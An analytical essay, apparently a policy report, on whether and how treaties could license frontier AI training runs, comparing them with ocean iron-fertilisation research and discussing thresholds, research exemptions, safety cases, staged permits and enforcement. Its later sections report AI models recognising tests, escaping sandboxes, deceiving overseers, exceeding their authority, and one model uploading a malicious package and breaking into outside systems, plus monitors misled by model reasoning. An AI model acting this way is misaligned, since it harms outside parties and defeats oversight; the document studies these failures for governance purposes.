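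2. The developer expects the model's loss on a shared test to fall below a stated value, or it does so during the run.

The first test would cover the 400-billion-weight model today. The more efficient version two years later, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would not meet that test, but it should have a similar loss and so meet the second. The student model might meet neither, because its total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and small models usually predict text less well than large ones. A company could also strengthen an existing model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which might hardly change its loss.

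A lower compute limit for reinforcement learning and distillation would close part of that gap, but it would cover many more companies. Capability tests could find some of the remaining models. The regulator could then stop further training but could not undo the training already done.

### How quickly the parties could change the list

Someone would have to keep revising the thresholds. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for longer. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. The treaty draft would let the treaty's institutions adjust its thresholds without new ratification.

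Even the London Protocol's faster procedure takes more than nine months to bring a proposal into effect. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by more than half in that time, so a threshold that was right when a government proposed it would be more than double the right level by the time it took effect.

The parties could avoid repeated votes by writing a schedule into the annex that cut the threshold to a third of its previous value each year unless they decided otherwise. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²² after five years. A hundred modern chips could do that much computation in about twelve days, so the rule would eventually apply to university departments and small firms. Monitoring them all would take much more work than monitoring a few large data centres.

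A limit on loss would not need adjusting as training methods became more efficient, because it would apply at the same loss whichever method was used. The parties would still have to revise it when they replaced the text used to measure loss, or learned that models at that level were safer or more dangerous than they had thought. Broad definitions of purpose could last for decades, while a list of techniques might need several additions a year.

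How fast the parties updated a list would also depend on who lost money from the delay. If the list names prohibited runs, developers can use a new method until the parties add it, so they and their governments gain from delay. Under a reverse list, developers can't use the method until the parties agree, which gives them and their governments a reason to supply evidence and press for a quick decision. States would therefore probably add entries to a reverse list faster, but the same pressure could lead them to permit a method before anyone understood it.

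## Could a frontier training run qualify as scientific research?

States would have to decide which of the listed training runs to permit as research. Almost any developer could apply for a research exemption, because a company training its next model tries out new methods, measures the results and usually publishes some of them. An exemption for every run that involves research would therefore cover all frontier training.

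### What European law counts as research

One of the EU AI Act's two research exemptions, article 2(8), covers research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, part of the preamble that explains the law, extends this to product-oriented research. A company building a chatbot to sell can therefore do much, perhaps all, of the work before the Act applies.

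The Act does not prohibit training, so article 2(8) mainly determines when a developer's duties begin. In a treaty that did prohibit training, the same wording could exempt every training run, because models are trained before they are released.

Article 2(6) is narrower, but it still applies once a model is in use. It covers models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text published by Mishcon de Reya). The Act does not define scientific research. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines it as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The regulation treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product-oriented. By analogy, an AI project would be scientific if it were small and contained and did not aim to improve a product.

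Two kinds of safety research fit this description well. Some researchers build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and test whether safety training removes the flaw. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal calculations do. OpenAI, for example, trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which made the calculations easier to follow. But Pistillo classes a new reinforcement learning method that fixes flaws in existing systems as product-oriented. On that reading, the more directly safety research makes products safer, the less likely it is to qualify.

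Pistillo admits that neither test is firm. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is not product development, and a general discovery about how networks learn can become the basis of the next product.

A public release ends the article 2(8) exemption and probably the article 2(6) one. Pistillo argues that a company may also end the article 2(8) exemption by letting its own staff use a model, though this is unsettled. That line would be awkward to draw, because OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, a trade article on medical AI, lists ways developers might exploit the unclear boundary, such as deploying a system offshore or splitting a model across several systems.

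### What pause proposals would allow

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict research as well as training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments monitor or prohibit work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, whatever the researchers' motives. Nobody could publish or teach the prohibited research. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady gains. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

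Safety researchers would keep some freedom under the draft:

- Below 10²² FLOP, they could train models without asking anyone, provided they were not doing restricted research.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- They could modify a model that already existed when the treaty took effect, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP, and with the same approval above 10²².
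- Beyond these limits they would need a special exemption. Officials could grant one for "safety evaluations" or other work they considered safe, and either the United States or China could veto it.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a parallel version of the draft, would require a two-thirds vote for special exemptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says these are for specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". A team that wanted to study safety in a new frontier model would find it hard to show that its run was narrow.

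The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is a ban above a compute limit. This would allow small safety experiments but, without exemptions, would stop large ones. The treaty described in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would have less need for a research exemption. Auditors would examine any developer above a compute threshold, and a network of government safety institutes could pause work that posed unacceptable risks, whether its purpose was scientific or commercial.

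Legislators drafting national bills have so far paid less attention to research. In September 2026, the American legislators Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary lists no exemption for research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Unless the final text made an exception, this might outlaw small models trained to deceive, which researchers use to learn how to detect deception.

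In Britain, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would require ministers to list automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant", meaning a technological or scientific objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The bill is now before parliament, but it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

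### Three runs and four criteria

Under the ocean framework, a government asks whether a proposal would produce knowledge the team could not reasonably get another way, whether anyone stands to profit, whether other scientists have reviewed the proposal, and whether the team will publish. Suppose three developers applied to train AI models under the same criteria.

| | Flagship model | Alignment study | Small safety test |
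|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company | A publicly funded laboratory | A university team |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Question | How much does a new reinforcement learning method improve the model? | Does a method that stops small models from hiding their mistakes still work at frontier scale? | Does a new safety method remove a harmful habit that the team has planted in a model? |
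| Plan for the weights | Sell access to the model | Delete them after two years | Publish them |

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The public laboratory would pretrain a model with 500 billion weights, copy it, and use its method on only one of the two copies so that it could compare them. Pretraining would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the later training 2 × 10²⁵ for each copy. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the training would cost just under $200 million. The university would need eight chips for about nine hours.

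The flagship run would add to knowledge, but the company would find it harder to show that it needed such a large run to get its answer, because it could try the new method on a series of smaller models and see how the benefit changed with size. It needs 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP because it wants the finished model. The judges in the whaling case similarly asked whether Japan's research required so many whales.

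The alignment team has a better case, but a reviewer should ask why it wants to pretrain a model. If a company lent it an existing frontier model, the team could go straight to the two copies and use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the compute it plans to use. It would need its own pretraining run only if the companies refused, or if its question were about pretraining itself, such as whether leaving certain texts out of the data makes a model safer. States could make requests like this rarer by requiring companies to give safety researchers access to their models. The university could hardly test its method with a smaller run than the one it proposes.

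The company fails the test of economic gain because it plans to sell access to the model it trains. The other two would sell nothing. But the London parties were worried about carbon credits when they barred economic gain, and their wording would not cover what a government might gain from the alignment study. A state with its own frontier model could use it for espionage or lend it to favoured industries without selling anything. An AI version of the criterion would have to cover strategic advantage as well as income.

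Reviewers would also be harder to find than they are for iron fertilisation experiments. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the top AI companies at about 5,000. They also cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Most of those people presumably work for the applicant or its competitors, and a competitor could learn a lot from the plans. Under the draft treaty, officials could read a developer's code and data at the training site, and a log would record what they opened. That would limit leaks, but reviewers would still remember what they had read. For the small test, many university researchers could do the review.

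The fourth criterion, publication, would work badly for frontier AI. Publishing the results of an iron experiment does little to help anyone cause harm, because a large operation still needs ships and a lot of iron. A full account of a frontier run could save a competitor much of the work of repeating it. The alignment team could publish how well its safety method performed and keep the pretraining details secret, but then other scientists could not check the whole experiment.

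Even the safety result might speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, grew partly out of safety research. It became a standard way to turn a language model into a commercial product.

The ocean framework calls for openness, but the MIRI draft would ban the publication of prohibited research and keep the details of official model tests secret by default. As a compromise, the team could deposit its complete records with an independent body, which would publish the safety findings and let vetted scientists check the rest. Publishing the small test would also carry a risk, though a milder one, because instructions for planting a habit that survives safety training could help someone sabotage a model. Openness is probably worth that risk for a model so small.

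### An experiment that makes the finished product

The small test would use a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁵ FLOP in the possible treaty entry, so a university would not need an exemption for it. The alignment study would need one, and it poses the main difficulty for the comparison with iron fertilisation.

An iron fertilisation experiment is a small version of what a company might do later. When it ends, the ship goes home and the patch disperses. If the results are good, anyone who wants to remove carbon on a large scale has to send out many more ships, and governments get another chance to refuse.

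A frontier training run produces a finished model. Suppose the alignment team used 50,000 chips. After about 80 days it would have both versions, and the same chips could then run around 100,000 copies of either one at once, each generating 50 tokens a second. This assumes that the chips run the model at only a quarter of the efficiency they reached in training. Either version could be used on a large scale without another training run, so a regulator who controlled only training would have no second chance to refuse.

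This contrast is slightly overstated. A newly trained model usually needs more work before it makes a good product, and a treaty could require another permit for that work. Some ocean trials also produce something that can be sold immediately, such as the carbon credits Running Tide sold for sinking wood. But the extra work on a model costs little compared with training it, and someone who stole the model would do that work without a permit. Running Tide's credits did not enable their buyers to sink more wood.

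The comparison with ocean research therefore works best for runs too small to need an exemption. For the alignment study, states would have to add conditions that the London framework does not contain.

### Would a limit on size be enough?

States could limit research runs to models no more capable than those already on sale. Each experiment would then add few new dangers, although forecasts of a model's abilities are uncertain. However, researchers could answer most questions equally well with an existing model, so these runs would mainly help those who wanted to change something about pretraining.

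A fixed cap also protects less well than the one-tonne limit on nerve agents. A government can use a small stock of sarin only once, but anyone with a single copy of a model can make as many more as the available computers can run.

A better rule would require a team to start small. The alignment researchers could test their method at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP before asking for anything larger. If it worked less well at each step, they would have learned most of what they wanted to know. If it worked equally well at every size, they could reasonably predict that it would work in a frontier run, but they couldn't be sure, because a more capable model might find a way to hide its mistakes that the smaller ones had missed. This risk is the strongest reason to do a frontier run, but also a reason to worry about doing one.

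### Sealing or deleting the weights

The team could instead train the full model and keep it in a sealed facility. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about one terabyte. If the only data link out of the building carried at most a gigabyte a day, which is still far more text than the researchers could read in that time, copying the model would take 1,000 days, longer than the two-year study. A thief could compress the weights to about a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 250 days, so the limit would have to be lower, at roughly 300 megabytes a day.

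That would protect against theft over the network, but not against an employee who copied the model onto a portable drive or a government that owned the building and later abandoned the restriction. A sealed facility would also have to keep the model off the internet during testing.

Deleting the weights at the end would shorten the period of risk, but the team would still know how to train another model, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Oversight could even add copies, since the MIRI draft lets officials ask for versions of a model during training and for the final one. Deletion would also prevent other researchers from repeating the tests on the same model.

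The permit would need to include the deletion date from the start. After two years, the laboratory would own a model that had cost nearly $200 million and might be helping other scientists, so its government would have good reasons to ask for an extension.

### Barring commercial use

A ban on sales would exclude the flagship model as its developer first described it. The company could reapply and promise to keep the model for research, then use it to write training data for a smaller model that it did sell, or to design its next system. Neither use would involve selling the research model, and both could be worth more to the company than subscriptions.

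The word "research" is therefore less reassuring in AI than in oceanography. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. They argued that companies were close to automating AI research fully and that this would pose serious risks. A model used only for AI research inside the laboratory could comply with a ban on commercial use and still pose those risks.

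A useful condition would therefore have to cover what a research model produces as well as the model itself. The permit could allow the team to run only the planned experiments, and prohibit anyone from using the weights or the model's output to train or design another general-purpose model. Others would have to be free to use the safety findings, or the study would be pointless. An inspector would sometimes find it hard to distinguish a safety finding from a design for another model.

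### A public or international laboratory

Some of these conditions would be easier to meet if a public body did the work. It would have no product to launch, and it could put the sealed facility under the control of several governments. CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, is the usual model. One of its teams announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in a paper signed by about 3,000 scientists, so a similar institution could find many of its reviewers among its own staff, without sending its plans to competitors.

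In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an international AI laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to halt development first, but they list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. They would also want alignment researchers to have a record of solving problems over several years.

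Public ownership would not remove every conflict of interest. When Germany reviewed the LOHAFEX iron experiment, the ministry that funded the institute made the final decision, and an international laboratory that judged its own proposals would be in a similar position. A separate body, with members from countries that did not host the laboratory, would have to approve each run. The laboratory's members would also argue over who could use the model, and a single site holding the world's most capable system would attract spies.

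Scher and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Who owns the computers matters much less if the main danger is that the model itself will act against people's wishes, though a shared laboratory could help a great deal if the main danger is a race between companies or countries.

### How strict should the exemption be?

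A strict exemption could block work that everyone wants done. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in models with advanced capabilities. If they are right, researchers cannot study those problems in small models. Yet their draft would leave little room for the alignment study, even with a borrowed model. The later training of each copy would use 200 times the limit for modifying existing models. A new safety method is also unlikely to be on a list of approved techniques, so the team would need permission even for medium-sized tests.

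Some companies hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. That would require capable models, which a strict rule might prevent anyone from training. Scher and colleagues call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and that systems strong enough to solve them would pose more of the same danger.

Existing models still have many unsolved problems, which strengthens the case for strictness. People can trick them into giving dangerous answers, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Researchers could work on these faults for years without a new frontier run if they had access to the weights and enough chips. The draft's limit on modifying existing models looks too low for this work. The parties could raise it for safety research inside monitored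 facilities while keeping the ban on new frontier pretraining.

A loose exemption would fail more completely. A company could call its flagship run an experiment, publish three papers about it and then apply to sell the model. Officials would be judging a finished product in which the company had invested a fortune, and would find it much harder to refuse than before the run. This sequence is normal under article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act, since a developer's research can lead to a product that then has to meet the Act's requirements. Under a treaty that prohibited training, the same sequence would let companies train commercial models as long as they delayed selling them.

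To prevent this, the parties could decide that nobody may ever put a model from a research run into general use, however safe it turns out to be. The rule would waste some good models, and a company that wanted to sell one would have to get a separate permit and train it again. But companies would have little reason to describe product development as research. The rule would also require a second decision between the experiment and commercial use, as ocean research already does.

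If the parties are unsure, they should probably begin with the strict version, because they can approve a rejected study a year later but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. This argument depends on how many countries join. If several capable states stayed outside and kept training larger models, delaying safety research by a year could be harmful, because the problems the research was meant to solve would arise anyway.

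## Could a proposed training run be assessed before it begins?

Officials would have to approve or reject the alignment study before the model's weights existed. They could inspect the building, the funding and the network connections, but they would have to rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities and behaviour.

### The ocean steps in AI terms

In the ocean framework, the impact hypothesis predicts how the iron will affect the sea. For a training run, it would predict what the model will be able to do and how it will tend to behave. These need separate predictions because a model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it never does so unprompted. The baseline would be what people can already do with existing models.

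In the text published by IMO, the exposure assessment describes where the iron will go and "any hazards if the substance reaches an unintended area". A model can also reach unintended places, because it runs programs during reinforcement learning and testing. For a training run, the team would list every computer, account and person the model could reach, and everyone who could copy its weights.

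That list must cover tests as well as training. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

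Monitoring a training run would mean testing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals, as monitoring ocean fertilisation means sampling the water. A checkpoint from pretraining follows instructions poorly, so the team would have to train a copy further before testing it, or they would underestimate what the model could do.

Contingency planning covers what happens if the impact hypothesis is wrong. In an iron experiment, the team may stop adding iron. In an AI training run, the team would write down in advance which results would make it pause the run and who could order the pause. OpenAI already has such a rule, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they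 are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it covers.

### A specimen assessment

A short assessment of the alignment study might look like this. All the results and limits are invented.

**Activity.** The laboratory will pretrain a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens. It will then copy the model and train both copies further, but apply its method for preventing hidden mistakes to only one. All this training will use a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over about 80 days. The team has already trained four pilot models, using 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

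**Exposure.** The models will run in one sealed building with no internet connection. Twelve people can access the weights, and it takes two of them to make a copy. Forty researchers can read the models' output.

**Impact hypothesis, monitoring and stopping conditions.** The team will test a checkpoint after every 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, or about every six days, and more often during later training.

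| Forecast | Test | The team stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a shared text will be 1.51 to 1.55 after pretraining | Continuous measurement | Loss falls below 1.51 |
| The finished models will solve 30 to 50 per cent of 200 secret hacking tasks; the largest pilot solved 18 per cent | Every checkpoint | A checkpoint solves more than half |
| Biologists will find the models' advice on dangerous experiments no more useful than a public model's | Blind comparison at three checkpoints | The biologists prefer the new model's advice in over 60 per cent of cases |
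| The models will try to leave the test network in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks that have no permitted solution | 3,000 such tasks at every checkpoint | A model tries once |
| No model will connect to a computer outside the building | Automatic check of network traffic | Staff can't explain a suspected connection within 30 minutes |

The smaller pilots solved almost none of the hacking tasks, so the hacking forecast is based mainly on one model. The tests do not cover persuasion or any ability the team has not thought of.

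The authority approves pretraining up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The team must then submit its results and a new forecast before it continues.

The forecast about outside connections depends mostly on the building, and an inspector could check much of it before any chips were switched on. The other forecasts depend on how well a large model can be predicted from small ones.

### What developers can forecast

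Loss is the easiest to predict. Say the four pilots had losses of 1.80, 1.70, 1.625 and 1.569. The improvements between them are 0.10, 0.075 and 0.056, so each tenfold increase in compute brings about three-quarters of the previous gain. The next gain should be about 0.042, which gives a loss of 1.53 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers call a regular pattern like this a scaling law, and usually write it as

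L = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and the team fits E, A and α to its pilots. In this example E is 1.40 and α is about 0.125. The method has worked at full scale. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The forecast holds only if the large run uses the same methods as the pilots. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected much weaker models. OpenAI might have foreseen the change from its own pilots, but an official with only published figures would not have. This is a good reason to require developers to hand over their pilot results.

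Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict because many useful tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a 50-step task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 61 per cent |

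A team that gave the weakest of these models 100 attempts would probably see no successes, and might conclude that the ability was far from emerging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data and found that scores improved predictably with scale only 39 per cent of the time. Small changes to an experiment could also completely change the relationship between scale and scores.

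Reinforcement learning makes a training run still harder to assess in advance, because even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have shown the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3.

The best recent evidence on whether dangerous abilities could be assessed before training is how long OpenAI took to assess them in a model it already had. On 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety rules. A model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and working out how to exploit them without human help.

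OpenAI needed until 1 September to conclude that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser. If the assessment took more than three weeks with the model available, a forecast made before training would have had to allow for a very wide range of outcomes.

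### When a model recognises a test

Behaviour is harder still to predict, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Today's models are probably better at recognising tests than the ones in the study.

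Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognising a test made OpenAI models less likely to break rules secretly. If so, test results would make the models look safer than they are.

Claude models have also made the opposite mistake, treating the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access.

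Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package that fifteen systems installed. The model then used a password or key leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for its behaviour. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task.

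Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company searched about 141,000 runs and found only six involved in the first three incidents. But in a similar exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. Running more of the old tests would hardly have helped, because none of them combined signs of a real system with a task that had no permitted solution.

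The specimen assessment has the same weakness. If a model makes no escape attempts in 3,000 tasks, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only for tasks like the ones the team thought of.

Two newer Claude models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of the rebuilt exercises, always after writing that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, Anthropic can't be sure how the models would act on real systems. The company calls it an open research problem to build tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use.

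Monitoring can fail in a related way when the monitor reads the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because that model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A permit should therefore require at least one monitor that cannot see the model's reasoning.

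### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's tests caught a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model had been trained. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

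Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date". In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 to behave at least as well as Astra.

Anthropic's models show a similar break. In simulated tasks, Opus 4.7 tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, in 48 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 35 per cent. The figure then rose to 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and fell to zero for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that most of the differences come from flawed training tasks that reward cheating. If so, an assessor might learn more from inspecting the planned training tasks than from the record of earlier models.

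Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers, but OpenAI had already trained it and the weights existed. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an earlier check, an alignment test that a model must pass before staff use it, but that test also requires a trained model.

### Safety cases

In aviation and nuclear power, operators often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator divides that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A regulator can then challenge individual steps in the argument instead of judging a collection of test results.

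For the alignment study, the main claim might be that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the building. The laboratory could support it in three ways:

- **The model can't get out.** The evidence would be the building, the network and the results of attempts to break through them. The laboratory could test all of this before training, using an existing model as the attacker.
- **The model isn't able to do serious harm.** The evidence would come from the pilots, and would be weakest for the largest model.
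- **The model won't try.** Before training there is almost no direct evidence for this, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little a well-behaved predecessor proves.

A safety case written before training would therefore depend mainly on containment. That could be enough for a sealed experiment, but it would be a poor argument for a commercial model, because the developer intends to release it.

No company is known to have completed a full safety case before starting a frontier run. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for safety case reviews before public launches and before some large-scale uses inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. But the requirement begins when the model reaches that level, so some of its training may already have happened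 under weaker safeguards.

OpenAI has come closest to moving the safety case ahead of training. On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make the argument hard to complete. The structured documents could use evidence from the model itself, since pretraining would usually be over by then and, as the word "continuing" suggests, reinforcement learning might already have begun.

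### Applying the rule on inadequate information

Under annex 5, a government must stop considering a proposal if it can't determine the likely effects. This rule is workable for iron experiments if only the effects of the experiment itself count, but that reading is harder to defend for a training run. Officials could determine the effects of the 80 days in the sealed building reasonably well, but the run also produces a finished model, whose effects would depend on what it can do and who gets hold of it. If those effects count, the rule would prohibit nearly every run that went well beyond existing models, because developers could get the missing information only by training the model. It would still allow small runs and runs that reproduce models people already understand.

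That result would make the exemption almost useless in a treaty meant to permit some frontier research, though supporters of a halt might welcome it. If later effects did not count, however, a laboratory could get a permit for any model by promising not to release it.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and while Astra's abilities were still uncertain. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, then restarted it on 28 August after setting new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was insisting that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems.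 A government applying a common rule could have required the same evidence from each of them.

### Permits in stages

An authority could build OpenAI's approach into the permit by approving a run one stage at a time. The team would forecast the results of each stage before running it, and would get permission for the next stage only if the forecast had been accurate enough. Officials would then never have to accept a prediction about a model far beyond any the team had tested.

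Stages can be separate models or pauses within one run. With separate models, smaller steps give better forecasts but use more compute. If each model uses r times as much compute as the one before, the earlier models together add at most 1/(r − 1) of the final run's compute. This maximum is about 11 per cent for tenfold steps, 50 per cent for threefold steps and 100 per cent for doubling.

Pausing a single run avoids that extra training but may leave chips idle. At $2 an hour each, the alignment study's 50,000 chips would cost about $34 million for a two-week pause. Four such pauses would add about $134 million to a run costing just under $200 million. The laboratory could reduce this cost by giving the chips other permitted work. It could also let training continue for a few days while officials studied the last checkpoint, but the model would change during their review.

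A model's behaviour can change a good deal between checkpoints. When Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Opus 5 averaged 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and 1.9 halfway through. In another run, the behaviour could get worse. Anthropic had not been tracking it closely before the incidents, so pausing at those checkpoints would not have revealed it. Officials should be able to add a test during a run when another developer reports a new problem.

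Staged permits also have a political weakness. By the last stage, the laboratory has spent most of its money and nearly finished the model, so its government will be reluctant to stop it. The permit should include a rule from the start that a failed forecast suspends approval until the team can explain the error. The rule should apply even if the model turned out safer than expected, because a team that can't explain the error has little reason to trust its next forecast.

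Each stage still produces weights that someone could steal, and a model can gain an ability between one checkpoint and the next. The authority would therefore have to require enough security at each stage for a model more capable than the team expects. For the first stage of the alignment study, that means building the sealed site before training starts, even though the team expects a model no more dangerous than those already on sale.

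## Could the rule be enforced, and would the leading AI states join?

For ocean fertilisation, the state where a ship loads or is registered issues the permit and has to enforce it. If nobody applies for a permit, the authorities depend on someone noticing the fertilisation. A crew member may talk, or a satellite may record a bloom, though the bloom might be natural. By then the iron is already in the water, as it was off Haida Gwaii.

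A large training run should be easier to stop. It stays in one place for weeks, draws as much electricity as a town, and needs chips that very few companies can make. A government could act through chip makers, data centre owners, electricity suppliers, or cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

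### What inspectors could measure

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an AI agreement and divides the work into three tasks: monitoring what known data centres do, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence about known data centres. Chips could keep records of their activity. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure things like power use. Staff could report violations in confidence or answer inspectors' questions, and intelligence agencies could run their own investigations. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods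 will probably remain beatable until engineers make much more progress.

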